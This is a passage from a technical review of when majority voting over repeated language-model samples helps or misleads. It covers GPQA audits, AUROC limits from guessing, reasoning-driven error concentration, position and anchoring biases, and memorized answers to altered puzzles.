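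These rates look less surprising once we work through the definition. With 64 samples in hand, a 64-sample vote has one outcome, which is right or wrong. If it is right, the question can't count as harmed. If it is wrong, accuracy on that question drops to zero from whatever share of samples had the right answer, even if that was only one in 64. Voting therefore "harms" every question that the vote gets wrong, except those where no sample was right. The vote was wrong on 63.1 percent of the questions for Qwen and 68.7 percent for Llama, so the harm rates mostly restate that these models fail most of GPQA. (Some of Qwen's questions had a few extra samples, but using only the first 64 gave the same count.)

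The losses can also be much smaller than the gains. A right answer that loses the vote has at most half the samples, so voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 points, and lowers it by only 1.6 if one sample in 64 was right. On a four-option question, a right answer can win with just over a quarter of the samples, which raises accuracy by nearly 75 points. Qwen's largest loss was 47 points and its largest gain was 66. Its average accuracy rose by 2.7 points, the same rise it would have had if all 112 harmed questions had lost 10 points each and 60 others had gained 27.5 each.

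Qwen's average gain, however, came entirely from the 47 questions used to form the prediction, which were easier. On the 151 test questions, its accuracy was 31.8 percent with or without voting. Per-question accuracy varied widely, and such a mixture of easy and hard questions can make accuracy rise and then fall as votes are added, but it doesn't guarantee that the change will be noticeable. On the test questions, Qwen's average moved by only about half a point between one vote and 64.

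Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy for both models:

| Agreement | Qwen questions | Qwen accuracy | Llama questions | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

The error rates at high agreement are stronger evidence against trusting agreement than the harm rate is. Qwen's answers were more accurate at high agreement but still wrong almost half the time. Llama's were wrong 71 percent of the time at high agreement, slightly more often than at lower agreement, although 35 questions are too few to establish a real decline in accuracy. Using agreement to decide which questions to put to a vote gave almost the same accuracy as always voting.

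Bahuguna has revised the paper twice. The latest version withdraws support for a separate test of how many votes to use, because its results changed with the random seed. The harm rates have remained stable. For example, breaking ties at random only moves Qwen's count to between 109 and 113. An attempt to extend the audit to three reasoning models failed because one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering.

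### Lucky guesses

AUROC is often a better basis than ECE for comparing audits. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, and with ten it moves in steps of 0.1, so ECE partly depends on how many samples the researchers drew. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* therefore uses AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers. But on multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses limit how high AUROC can go.

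*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) derives this limit by assuming that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the chance that a guess is correct, and K the share of questions where it knows the answer. Then a = K + (1 − K)c, which gives K = (a − c)/(1 − c).

One model in the paper had an accuracy of 0.386 on a test with four options, so c, the chance of guessing correctly, is 0.25, and K, the share of answers known, is 0.181. On 1,000 such questions, there would be 181 known answers and 819 guesses, of which about 205 would be right and 614 wrong. A perfect confidence score would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but it could not separate the right guesses from the wrong ones, because the model's uncertainty would be the same for both.

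If we pick one of the 386 right answers at random, there is a 47 percent chance that the model knew it. In that case, the perfect score always ranks it above a wrong answer. Otherwise it does so half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.735, or in general

½(1 + K/a)

Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605 in this case, which is nearly half of the way from chance (0.5) to the limit of 0.735. It would seem close to useless if measured against a limit of 1.

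For the small models in the GPQA audit, the same formula gives limits of about 0.63 for Llama, whose vote was right on 31.3 percent of the questions, and about 0.71 for Qwen. Even a perfect confidence score would have looked weak for Llama, so the failure of agreement on that model is little evidence about agreement in general.

But random guessing can't explain the errors at high agreement. If a model guessed afresh in each of 64 samples, it would almost never give the same option 48 times. If it gives a wrong option that often, it has a real preference for that option. The limit also depends on the assumption that models either know the answer or guess. A model with partial knowledge, such as one that can rule out two of the four options, could have an AUROC above the limit.

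The limit is useful for comparing models that differ in accuracy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* compared models with and without reasoning at two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters. On GPQA, reasoning raised the limit at both sizes, from 0.876 to 0.927 for the larger pair, but agreement separated right from wrong answers better without reasoning. Because the limit rose, lucky guesses can't explain the worse separation with reasoning. The result also contrasts with the improvement Ding found with chain-of-thought prompts, though the models differ and prompting a model to reason is not the same as training it to.

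### Earlier results in favor of agreement

Several earlier audits found agreement more useful, often on easier questions. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that repetition among samples was a relatively good confidence signal on ordinary factual questions and helped more on ambiguous ones.

Lyu and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4 and the Llama family, on nine sets of reasoning questions, with 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4. They evaluated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For GPT-4, confidence based on agreement among the samples scored 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better of two methods that asked the model to state its confidence. For Llama 70B, agreement scored 0.154, compared with 0.252 for the probability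 of the generated text. Agreement did better than the other methods in nearly every test.

Agreement also scored better on larger models. Its Brier score fell from 0.232 to 0.204 to 0.154 as Llama grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the later finding about GPT-4.1, but a Brier score can also improve because the model is more accurate. A method that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy, would score 0.25 for a model that is right half the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90 percent of the time. Part of the improvement with size may therefore reflect more correct answers rather than a closer link between agreement and correctness.

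The most favorable of the older results comes from OpenAI. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The researchers put each question to each of four OpenAI models 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy.

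For all four models, answers that appeared more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy roughly equaled frequency, so an answer that appeared in 70 of 100 samples was right about 70 percent of the time. GPT-4o was less well calibrated, and the smaller version of each model was worse than the larger one. Reward-based training and long reasoning gave no reason to expect o1-preview to be so well calibrated.

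The questions were also hard. Human trainers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This removed many questions that the models reliably got right but allowed ones they reliably got wrong. o1-preview got only 42.7 percent right when it answered each question once.

The close match may partly reflect how Wei and colleagues grouped the answers. They matched the answers' text, which lowers the measured frequency of the top answer when its wording varies and would make an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is. The prompt asked for a confidence figure along with a best guess, and the paper doesn't report how much the wording of the answers varied.

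A test of a small open model a year later produced similar rankings. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) drew five samples per question from Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 0.7. Sample consistency had an AUROC of about 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on SQuAD, where the answers are in a supplied passage. The probability of the model's answer had a higher AUROC on both, about 0.84.

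Consistency looked underconfident in this study, averaging 0.38 on TriviaQA when accuracy was 0.51. Part of that gap may come from the formula Hobelsberger and colleagues used, which averages the similarity of every pair of samples. If four of five answers are the same and the fifth is completely different, the most common answer has a share of 0.8, but only six of the ten pairs match, so the average similarity is 0.6. Calibration figures for "consistency" are therefore not comparable across studies that calculate it differently.

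### Newer models

Evidence on more recent commercial models is thin. Most of it comes from studies that drew few samples or changed the question between attempts.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared single answers with votes over five samples on the American law school admission test. It tested models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On an official test of 77 questions, GPT-5 got 75 right with or without voting, and its five samples agreed on 75. Voting has little chance to help or harm when a model's samples nearly always agree. Claude Opus 4 got two more questions right with voting, and voting lowered no listed model's score.

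Both of GPT-5's wrong answers were in the logical reasoning section, where it was unanimous on 49 of the 50 questions, so at least one of those wrong answers was unanimous. Two errors are far too few to estimate how often its errors are unanimous.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, asks each question with two different sets of documents. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to make an error on the second set after an error on the first as after a right answer, and a Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely. *MortarBench* concludes that the "overwhelming majority" of errors come from false beliefs rather than random variation.

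The ratios don't support such a strong conclusion, because even independent errors look correlated when easy and hard questions are pooled. If a model errs at random on 2 percent of attempts at easy questions and 60 percent of attempts at hard ones, and one question in ten is hard, the ratio is about ten. A high ratio shows that errors are concentrated on certain questions, but not that the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

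*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 repeat the same wrong answers to financial questions when the wording, option labels or language change, among other changes. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models were right about 90 percent of the time, and 60 percent of their errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 77.7 percent of those consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. This is a harder test of stability than repeating one prompt, because the questions changed.

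A check for inconsistency would miss 60 percent of these errors, but the share of consistent answers that are wrong could be much lower. Out of 1,000 answers, about 900 would be right and 100 wrong, and 60 of the wrong ones would be consistent. If 800 of the right answers were also consistent, about 7 percent of consistent answers would be wrong. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, that share was 48 percent, mainly because the model got about half of the questions wrong.

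Recent models can still be wrong often when their samples mostly agree. Ding ran a small check with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions and no control over temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 had agreement of at least 0.8 on 88 percent of the questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. The error rate at high agreement on one benchmark is therefore a poor estimate for another benchmark where the model's accuracy is very different.

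## Experiments that isolate the source of repeated errors

Audits can show that a model repeats an error but not why, because they compare models that differ in size, training data and post-training at once. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one factor and keep the rest the same. Asaad Althoubi did this for reasoning in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), using Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba that can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights.

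Althoubi drew eight samples per question from the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The 1,171 questions came from five benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME, GPQA-Diamond, AMC (an easier math competition than AIME) and MMLU-Pro (a ten-option test of general knowledge). The smaller model still wrote about 1,700 tokens per question with the switch off, compared with about 7,100 with it on, so the experiment compares short working with long reasoning.

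### How often two wrong answers match

Voting can rescue a question that the model usually gets wrong, but only if the wrong answers differ from one another. Althoubi measures this with the collision index, the chance that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with four giving one wrong answer and two giving another. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of wrong samples. Both samples come from the group of four in 4 × 3 = 12 pairs and from the group of two in 2 × 1 = 2 pairs, so the index is 14/30, or 0.47. It would be 1 if all six matched and 0 if all six differed. The group of four wins the vote here, but the two right samples would win if the six wrong answers all differed.

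Averaged over the questions with at least two wrong samples, the index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The median rise was 0.13. If the switch made no difference, the probability of ten rises out of ten would be about one in a thousand. But the same two models answered all five benchmarks, so these aren't ten independent tests, and both models come from one family.

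Althoubi also counted distinct answers. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave 339 with reasoning and 522 without. This is weaker evidence, because the count includes right answers and a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to produce a new answer. About 170 of the model's 4,000 samples were wrong with reasoning and about 620 without, so the number of distinct answers would probably have fallen anyway. The collision index avoids this problem because it is calculated only from pairs of wrong answers.

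The index also has a selection problem. With reasoning on, the smaller model had two or more wrong samples on only 25 MATH-500 questions, versus 117 with reasoning off. Those 25 may be questions that tend to produce one particular mistake whether or not the model reasons. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on the questions where both modes had at least two wrong samples. This left too few AMC questions to compare for the larger model, but the index rose in all nine remaining comparisons, by a median of 0.12.

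The individual comparisons are imprecise, and only three of the nine confidence intervals exclude zero, all of them on multiple-choice tests (the paper's text gives four, but its table lists three). The argument therefore depends on the results consistently going in the same direction.

The weights and the questions stayed the same, so turning reasoning on probably caused the extra matching in these two models. We can't tell which feature of the reasoning mode is responsible, but it could be the length of the reasoning or the way Qwen3 was trained to reason. Althoubi also cites earlier work in which forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied, so more reasoning does not always concentrate errors.

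### Fewer questions for the vote to lose

Reasoning also made the models right more often, which matters for voting because a vote is nearly always right when most of the samples are. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right. Across the ten comparisons, these questions made up an average of 36.9 percent of the total without reasoning and 13.6 percent with it. The size of the drop varied widely. For the smaller model, the share fell from 80 to 17 percent on AIME but only from 47 to 34 percent on GPQA.

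Reasoning leaves far fewer questions on which only a few samples are right, but it also makes the vote less likely to pick the right answer on those that remain. When one to three of the smaller model's eight samples were right, the vote picked the right answer 13 percent of the time without reasoning and 6.7 percent with it. If there were 270 such questions without reasoning and 100 with it, the vote would get about 235 wrong without reasoning and 93 wrong with it.

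The rescue rates are uncertain, and those for reasoning models are measured on few questions. Reasoning models had the lower rate in 13 of 16 pairings with non-reasoning models, but chance could produce such a result about one time in ten.

Althoubi's claim that the two effects roughly cancel is about how much voting helps. On MATH-500, moving from one sample to eight raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the paper's four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four without reasoning. The reasoning models had much less room to improve because they were already right about 96 percent of the time, so the difference in points overstates how much concentrated errors limit voting. In both groups, voting closed about 25 percent of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100 percent. The shares were also similar within each Qwen3 pair, at 31 percent with reasoning and 32 without for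 the smaller model, and 29 and 30 for the larger.

This balance did not hold on the other four benchmarks combined, where voting closed 16 percent of the gap for reasoning models and 9 percent for the others. The gap also includes questions that no sample got right, which voting could not fix. The results are good evidence that concentrated errors did not noticeably reduce the benefit of voting in these models, but weaker evidence that two effects of equal size cancelled out.

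### Whether reasoning explains the earlier audits

Bahuguna left open why agreement was such a poor guide on GPQA. Althoubi proposes that agreement fails because reasoning concentrates the errors that agreement would need to expose. That can't be the cause in Bahuguna's audit, because Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B have no reasoning mode. The GPT-4.1 models in Ding's audit weren't trained as reasoning models either.

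Qwen3's errors were already concentrated with reasoning off. A GPQA question has three wrong options, so if wrong answers were spread evenly over them, two would match a third of the time. The smaller Qwen3 model's index was 0.65 without reasoning, which is 0.32 above that level. Reasoning added another 0.12. Most of the concentration on this benchmark therefore comes from something other than reasoning.

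Turning reasoning off also did not make agreement worse at ranking answers. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.869 with reasoning off and 0.805 with it on for the smaller model, and 0.893 and 0.830 for the larger. If reasoning were the main reason agreement is unreliable, audits of models without reasoning should have found agreement fairly reliable. On GPQA alone, the AUROC was almost the same with reasoning off and on, at 0.735 and 0.742 for the smaller model and 0.772 and 0.773 for the larger. The paper's text says the non-reasoning versions did better on GPQA, but that is true only relative to the lower limit that lucky guesses put on their scores.

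A minority of Qwen3's samples were right on 47 percent of GPQA questions. Althoubi also treats this as a replication of Bahuguna's finding that voting harmed 56.6 percent of questions. The two figures measure different things, since Bahuguna's excludes questions with no right sample. They are similar mainly because GPQA is hard for both models.

### The order of the options

In multiple-choice questions, the order of the options is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of errors, because it is the same in every repeated sample. A model with no information about the answer to a four-option question might pick option B 70 percent of the time and each other option 10 percent. Fifty samples will then show agreement of about 0.7 on whichever answer is labelled B. If the researcher reshuffles the options before each sample and counts the answers by content, each answer gets about 25 percent.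 The model still prefers B, but this no longer favors any one answer, so agreement is low, as it should be when the model has no information about the answer.

Ding ran a version of this test on 48 GPQA questions, with the right answers spread evenly over the four letters. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. After shuffling, the accuracy of the vote fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1.

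These drops are hard to interpret. The confidence intervals for mini overlap (0.35 to 0.65 before shuffling, 0.19 to 0.41 after). More importantly, the right answers were already spread evenly across the letters, so a simple preference for certain letters should do about as much harm before shuffling as after. The drop could be chance, or the model might have been trained on some of the questions with the options in their original order.

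Ding's other results are better evidence for an effect of position. The answer with the same content won the vote in every order on only 35 percent of the questions with mini and 56 percent with GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D about 15 or 16 percent of the time, whatever answer was there, when an even spread would give 25 percent. Only the order changed, so it must have caused many of the changed votes, though some close votes would have flipped by chance. When repeated samples agree on a letter in one fixed order, the agreement is therefore partly due to position.

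Althoubi argues that the position of the answer options can't explain why reasoning made wrong answers match more often, because the weights and the prompt stayed the same. This is too strong for the multiple-choice tests, because a model could prefer certain positions more strongly with reasoning than without it, or the reverse. Only shuffling the options in both modes would rule this out. The math questions have no options, so position can't affect them, and errors became more concentrated there too.

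A complete test would also separate the effect of reordering the options from the effect of taking extra samples. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) compares a vote over eight orderings of the options with a vote over eight repeats of the original order. Both votes use eight model calls, so any difference in accuracy comes from the change in order.

### Where the evidence sits in a long prompt

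Position can matter in the same way when a model has to find information in a long text. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, Byerly and Khashabi (2024) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They put that document at the beginning, middle or end without changing the question. In one task the model had to answer the question, and in the other it had to name the right document. All the models they tested are from 2024, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

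With 30 documents, Qwen2.5 7B answered about 15 percent less accurately when the right document was in the middle than when it was at either end. In the document-naming task, accuracy fell steadily as the right document moved later. When it was last of 30, none of the eight samples named it in nearly 60 percent of cases. In one example from the paper, seven of the eight samples took their answer from the first document when the right one was last.

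Only the document's position changed, so this design establishes that position causes errors. It also shows that repeated samples share those errors. Moving the document changes the distribution that every sample comes from, so this is again a shared preference, although Byerly and Khashabi describe it as a failure of independence.

The further claim that self-consistency amplifies the bias has weaker support. In both tasks, GPT-4o read the eight responses and selected the best one, rather than counting votes. The baseline was a single greedy answer, while the eight samples were drawn at temperature 1. A loss of accuracy could therefore come from the higher temperature or from GPT-4o's choices. Measuring amplification would require comparing a vote among the eight samples with a single sample at the same temperature.

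The pattern of losses doesn't fit amplification well either. In the document-naming task, self-consistency lowered some models' accuracy by 20 to 25 percent, and the loss was largest when the right document came early. Single answers were most accurate at those positions, so self-consistency narrowed the gap between positions. However, accuracy at later positions was often too low to fall by that much. The best evidence for amplification is that drawing more samples reduced accuracy further in this task, although GPT-4o was still choosing the answer.

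Byerly and Khashabi did use ordinary majority voting on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages of around 5,000 words. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of any of the eight models. It reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 4 to 8 points and changed the others very little. They did not rearrange the passages in this test, so it can't show whether position caused the losses.

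### Planted anchors

Researchers can also create a bias on purpose. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number mentioned beforehand, even an irrelevant one. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) added anchoring hints to questions for GPT-4 and averaged the model's answers. On one question, the average was 10.00 without a hint, 13.52 with one hint and 8.73 with another. The model reasoned step by step in both hinted versions, so reasoning did not remove the effect. Telling the model to ignore the hint or reflect on its answer did not reliably help either.

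Later experiments found the same effect in other models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) put different anchors before identical questions and found significant shifts in the answers, though the shifts were smaller in reasoning models. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured the probabilities that six open models gave to candidate answers. The anchors mostly shifted these probabilities in the expected direction, but the size of the shift varied a lot between models. The share of samples that give each answer at temperature 1 should therefore shift too.

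These controlled experiments show that the planted number causes the shift. They measure changes in averages and probabilities. The effect of further sampling on the bias depends on how the answers are combined.

Averaging doesn't remove bias. With the first hint, a thousand more samples would make the estimate of 13.52 more precise but no closer to 10. Similarly, in the experiment with the invented hobby of "glubbing", the grades in the prompt were a deliberately introduced bias, and the average of 100 samples moved with them.

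A vote can either remove a planted bias or greatly increase it. Suppose a model answers A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and a hint favors B. The table shows how often B is the final answer:

| Prompt | Single sample | Vote over 201 samples |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 30% | almost never |
| Weak hint | 45% | 8% |
| Strong hint | 55% | 92% |

The weak hint raises B's chance by 15 percentage points in a single sample but by only 8 in the vote, and its effect disappears if the vote includes enough samples. The strong hint raises B's chance by 25 points in a single sample and by 92 in the vote. The outcome depends on whether the hint makes B more probable than A. An experiment could show how often each case occurs in practice by planting hints of different strengths and comparing single samples with votes.

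Varying the prompt is more promising than repeating it. In the GPT-4 example, the average of the two hinted results is 11.1, which is closer to 10 than either result alone. When a single prompt contained both hints, the average was 10.07. This is only one question, and the approach requires hints that bias the answer in opposite directions. Such hints are easier to write when the researcher introduced the bias than when the bias is unknown.

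### How much a stable preference explains

Each of these experiments tests one possible source of bias. Zhang and colleagues instead asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers follows from a stable preference for particular wrong answers to each question, whatever causes that preference.

Suppose we have several batches of samples for a question and set one aside. In the remaining batches, the right answer gets 20 percent of the votes, wrong answer B gets 60 percent and wrong answer C gets 20 percent. The method simulates many new batches with these probabilities, keeps those in which a wrong answer gets the most votes, and records their average agreement, which is a little over 0.6. If agreement in the held-out batch is also about 0.6, the stable preference accounts for all of that agreement. If it is 0.8, the preference accounts for about three quarters.

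Zhang and colleagues repeated this for each question with at least one batch that voted for a wrong answer and another batch to learn from. The table gives simulated agreement as a fraction of observed agreement:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Five Qwen and Gemma models | 1.00 to 1.01 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

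A simulation that spread the GPT-4.1 models' wrong votes evenly over the wrong options reproduced only 34 to 55 percent of the observed agreement. Much of the agreement therefore came from the models' tendency to pick particular wrong answers.

The fractions above 1 come from estimating preferences with few votes. Each Qwen and Gemma estimate used three batches of 32, and chance variation in a small sample makes some wrong answers look more popular than they are. When Zhang and colleagues simulated votes from known preferences, the method gave a fraction of 1.00 using the true preferences and exceeded 1 by about the observed amount using estimated ones.

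We should expect a fraction of 1 for the Qwen and Gemma models because Zhang and colleagues sent every batch with the same prompt and settings. All the votes on a question therefore came from one answer distribution, as the simulation assumes. The result is useful for checking the method, but we learn little about the models from it.

By the same reasoning, the remainder for GPT-4.1 suggests that the batches for a question did not all come from one distribution. These batches came from Ding's course, where participants each wrote their own prompts. Suppose half the prompts lead a model to give wrong answer X 90 percent of the time and wrong answer Y 10 percent, and the other half reverse those percentages. Every batch has agreement of about 0.9. But if we pool many batches to estimate the model's preference, X and Y each get about half the votes. Batches of 50 votes simulated from that estimate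 have average agreement of about 0.56, only 62 percent of the observed agreement. In this example, no sample influenced any other, so the gap comes entirely from differences in the wording of the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of batches from GPT-4.1 mini on the same question. The winning answer changed between batches in 40 percent of the pairs on GPQA and 82 percent on AIME. Even among GPQA pairs with agreement of at least 0.98, it changed 17 percent of the time. This suggests that the two batches sometimes came from different distributions, because a near-unanimous answer would almost never change between batches drawn from the same one.

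The number of batches also fits this explanation, because pooling more prompts with different preferences would flatten the estimate further. GPT-4.1 mini without chain of thought averaged almost seven batches per question, compared with about 2.5 for the other GPT-4.1 conditions, and had the lowest fraction on both benchmarks. Prompts may not be the only difference, since the participants also wrote their own code and nobody recorded the model versions. On AIME, the simulation with varying preferences produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement. Such variation could therefore more than explain the remainder, although the simulation models it inaccurately.

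The two groups differ both in their models and in how the samples were collected, so Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have identified a cause. Sending GPT-4.1 several batches with one fixed prompt would separate the two explanations.

The decomposition also doesn't identify the source of a stable preference. A misconception learned in training, a favored option position and an ambiguous question would all produce the same result. Comparing models from different companies provides some evidence. Ding found 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and the models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. About 5 matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model chose each wrong letter. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar excess of matches, while the result for Claude Opus 4.7 was less clear.

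Such matches suggest that some repeated errors come from something the models share, such as similar training text or the questions themselves. The comparison covered only 46 questions and didn't vary them, so it can't distinguish between these causes. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models were marked wrong on six of the questions. For one of these, the answer key lists B and all four models chose D, so the mistake may be in the key.

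## Questions outside the training distribution

A model's answers come from patterns in its training text, so agreement among repeated samples may mean something different on questions unlike anything in that text. The calibration theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers only questions that resemble the training data. A question may not resemble that data because its subject is rare, such as the mayor of a small town. It may also be a famous problem with one detail changed so that the famous answer is wrong, or concern something that happened after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends.

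Researchers also call a dataset "out of distribution" when they did not fit their confidence measure on it. The questions in such a dataset may still resemble the model's own training data.

### Hard questions can be familiar

Models can do badly on a benchmark that is within their training distribution. For example, the training text may include a very hard competition problem with its full solution but not a riddle that a child could solve. GPQA's questions are hard, but they concern sciences that textbooks cover at length.

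*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports results that separate difficulty from familiarity. It tested models on 279 problems from the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of American competition problems. Of these, 164 came from the part published for training models and 115 from the part reserved for testing. Llama 3.1 8B solved 45 percent of the training problems and 24 percent of the test problems. MetaMath 13B, a math-specific model, solved 32 percent and 5 percent. The problems in the two groups differ but have the same difficulty rating, so familiarity probably explains much of the gap. The stronger models had little or no gap, and o1-mini solved about 94 percent of both groups.

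### How a remembered answer can win the vote

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick in *The Riddle Riddle* by having him leave on Monday, three days after Friday.

Suppose we give a model each version 100 times. In 60 samples it recognizes the riddle and gives the remembered answer. In the other 40 it works the answer out, and gets it right 80 percent of the time. These invented numbers give the following counts:

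| Final answer | Original riddle | Altered riddle |
|---|---|---|
| Friday is the horse | 92 | 60 |
| Monday is three days after Friday | 0 | 32 |
| Something else | 8 | 8 |

On the original riddle, recall and reasoning lead to the same answer, and the vote is right with agreement of 0.92. On the altered riddle, the model uses each exactly as often as before, but they lead to different answers. Single-sample accuracy falls from 92 to 32 percent, and the vote returns the horse, which is now wrong. Agreement falls to 0.60, but a vote over many samples would still give this wrong answer nearly every time.

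Let r be the probability that the model recalls the old answer, and w the probability that it finds the right answer when it doesn't. The old answer then has probability r and the right answer has probability (1 − r)w. If the other errors are scattered, the old answer wins the vote when

r > w/(1 + w)

For w = 0.8, the threshold is 0.44. If the model recalled the old answer in 40 samples, the right answer would win the vote 48 to 40. For w = 0.3, the threshold is 0.23, so a remembered answer needs a smaller share of the samples to win when the problem is hard for the model to solve.

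A drop in accuracy on altered problems is therefore not evidence of amplification. To show amplification, a study has to count how often each answer appears for each problem, or compare votes with single samples under the same settings.

### How often the old answer comes back

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) gives three conditions for altering a puzzle fairly. The new puzzle should look like the old one, need the same kind of reasoning at about the same difficulty, and have a single solution that differs from the old solution. If the new puzzle is also harder, lower accuracy may not be due to memorization.

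Huang and colleagues wrote two versions of each MATH problem, both with answers that differ from the original's. The original method still solves one version, but the other needs a harder method despite only small changes in wording. The last column of the table shows how many errors on the harder version matched the original problem's answer.

| Model | Original | Same method | New method | Errors matching the old answer |
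|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94% | 95% | 78% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92% | 91% | 78% | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 62% | 39% | 14 of 169 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 32% | 10% | 18 of 251 |

The extra difficulty could explain much of the fall in accuracy on the harder version. For each of the 18 models, between 3 and 16 percent of errors matched the old answer. Stronger models tend to have higher percentages because they make fewer other errors. Each model made between 5 and 18 matching errors. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that larger models make fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. However, Huang and colleagues counted one answer per problem, so their results don't show whether a model would repeat it.

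These counts understate the influence of memory, because a model can apply the old method to the new problem and reach a new wrong answer. The researchers inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorization caused 40 percent of o1-mini's errors and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If a model applied the old method in every sample, the samples could agree on a wrong answer that matches nothing in its training text.

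A model that has memorized a solution can also fail on a changed version of the problem without repeating the old answer. MetaMath solved 53 of the 164 problems from the training part, but only 12 of their same-method versions. Of its 258 errors on all the same-method versions, only 13 matched the old answer. If the other errors vary from sample to sample, agreement between samples will fall along with accuracy, as it should.

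Huang and colleagues repeated two of the harder problems 20 times each. One asks for the chance that three presenters, chosen in order from ten people at a round table, sit next to each other in that order. The right answer is 1/36, and the answer to the original problem, which ignores order, is 1/12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in half the trials, and about three of its ten errors (30 percent) came from reverting to the original condition. On the other problem, o1-mini was right in 15 trials and reverted to the original question in the other five. On both problems, the answer recalled from the original would have lost a vote among the 20 samples. The researchers picked these problems as illustrations, so the results don't show how often a recalled answer would lose.

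When the prompt also included the original problem and its solution as an example, 24 of o1-mini's right answers to the harder version became wrong and 24 wrong answers became right. Some answers would have changed if the model had simply been run again, so these counts don't measure the example's misleading effect alone.

Puzzles made trivial by a small change provide a better control. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the researchers moved the trivial puzzle to a different context that required the same reasoning, so the familiar wording must have caused many of the errors. Voting can usually remove these errors if a model recalls the original solution in a fifth of its samples on every puzzle, but not if it does so in every sample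 on a fifth of the puzzles.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants. The paper describes models as confidently reproducing solutions that no longer fit. However, it measured accuracy at temperature zero, not agreement across repeated samples, so it does not show that repeated sampling amplifies these errors.

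### Altered riddles with newer models

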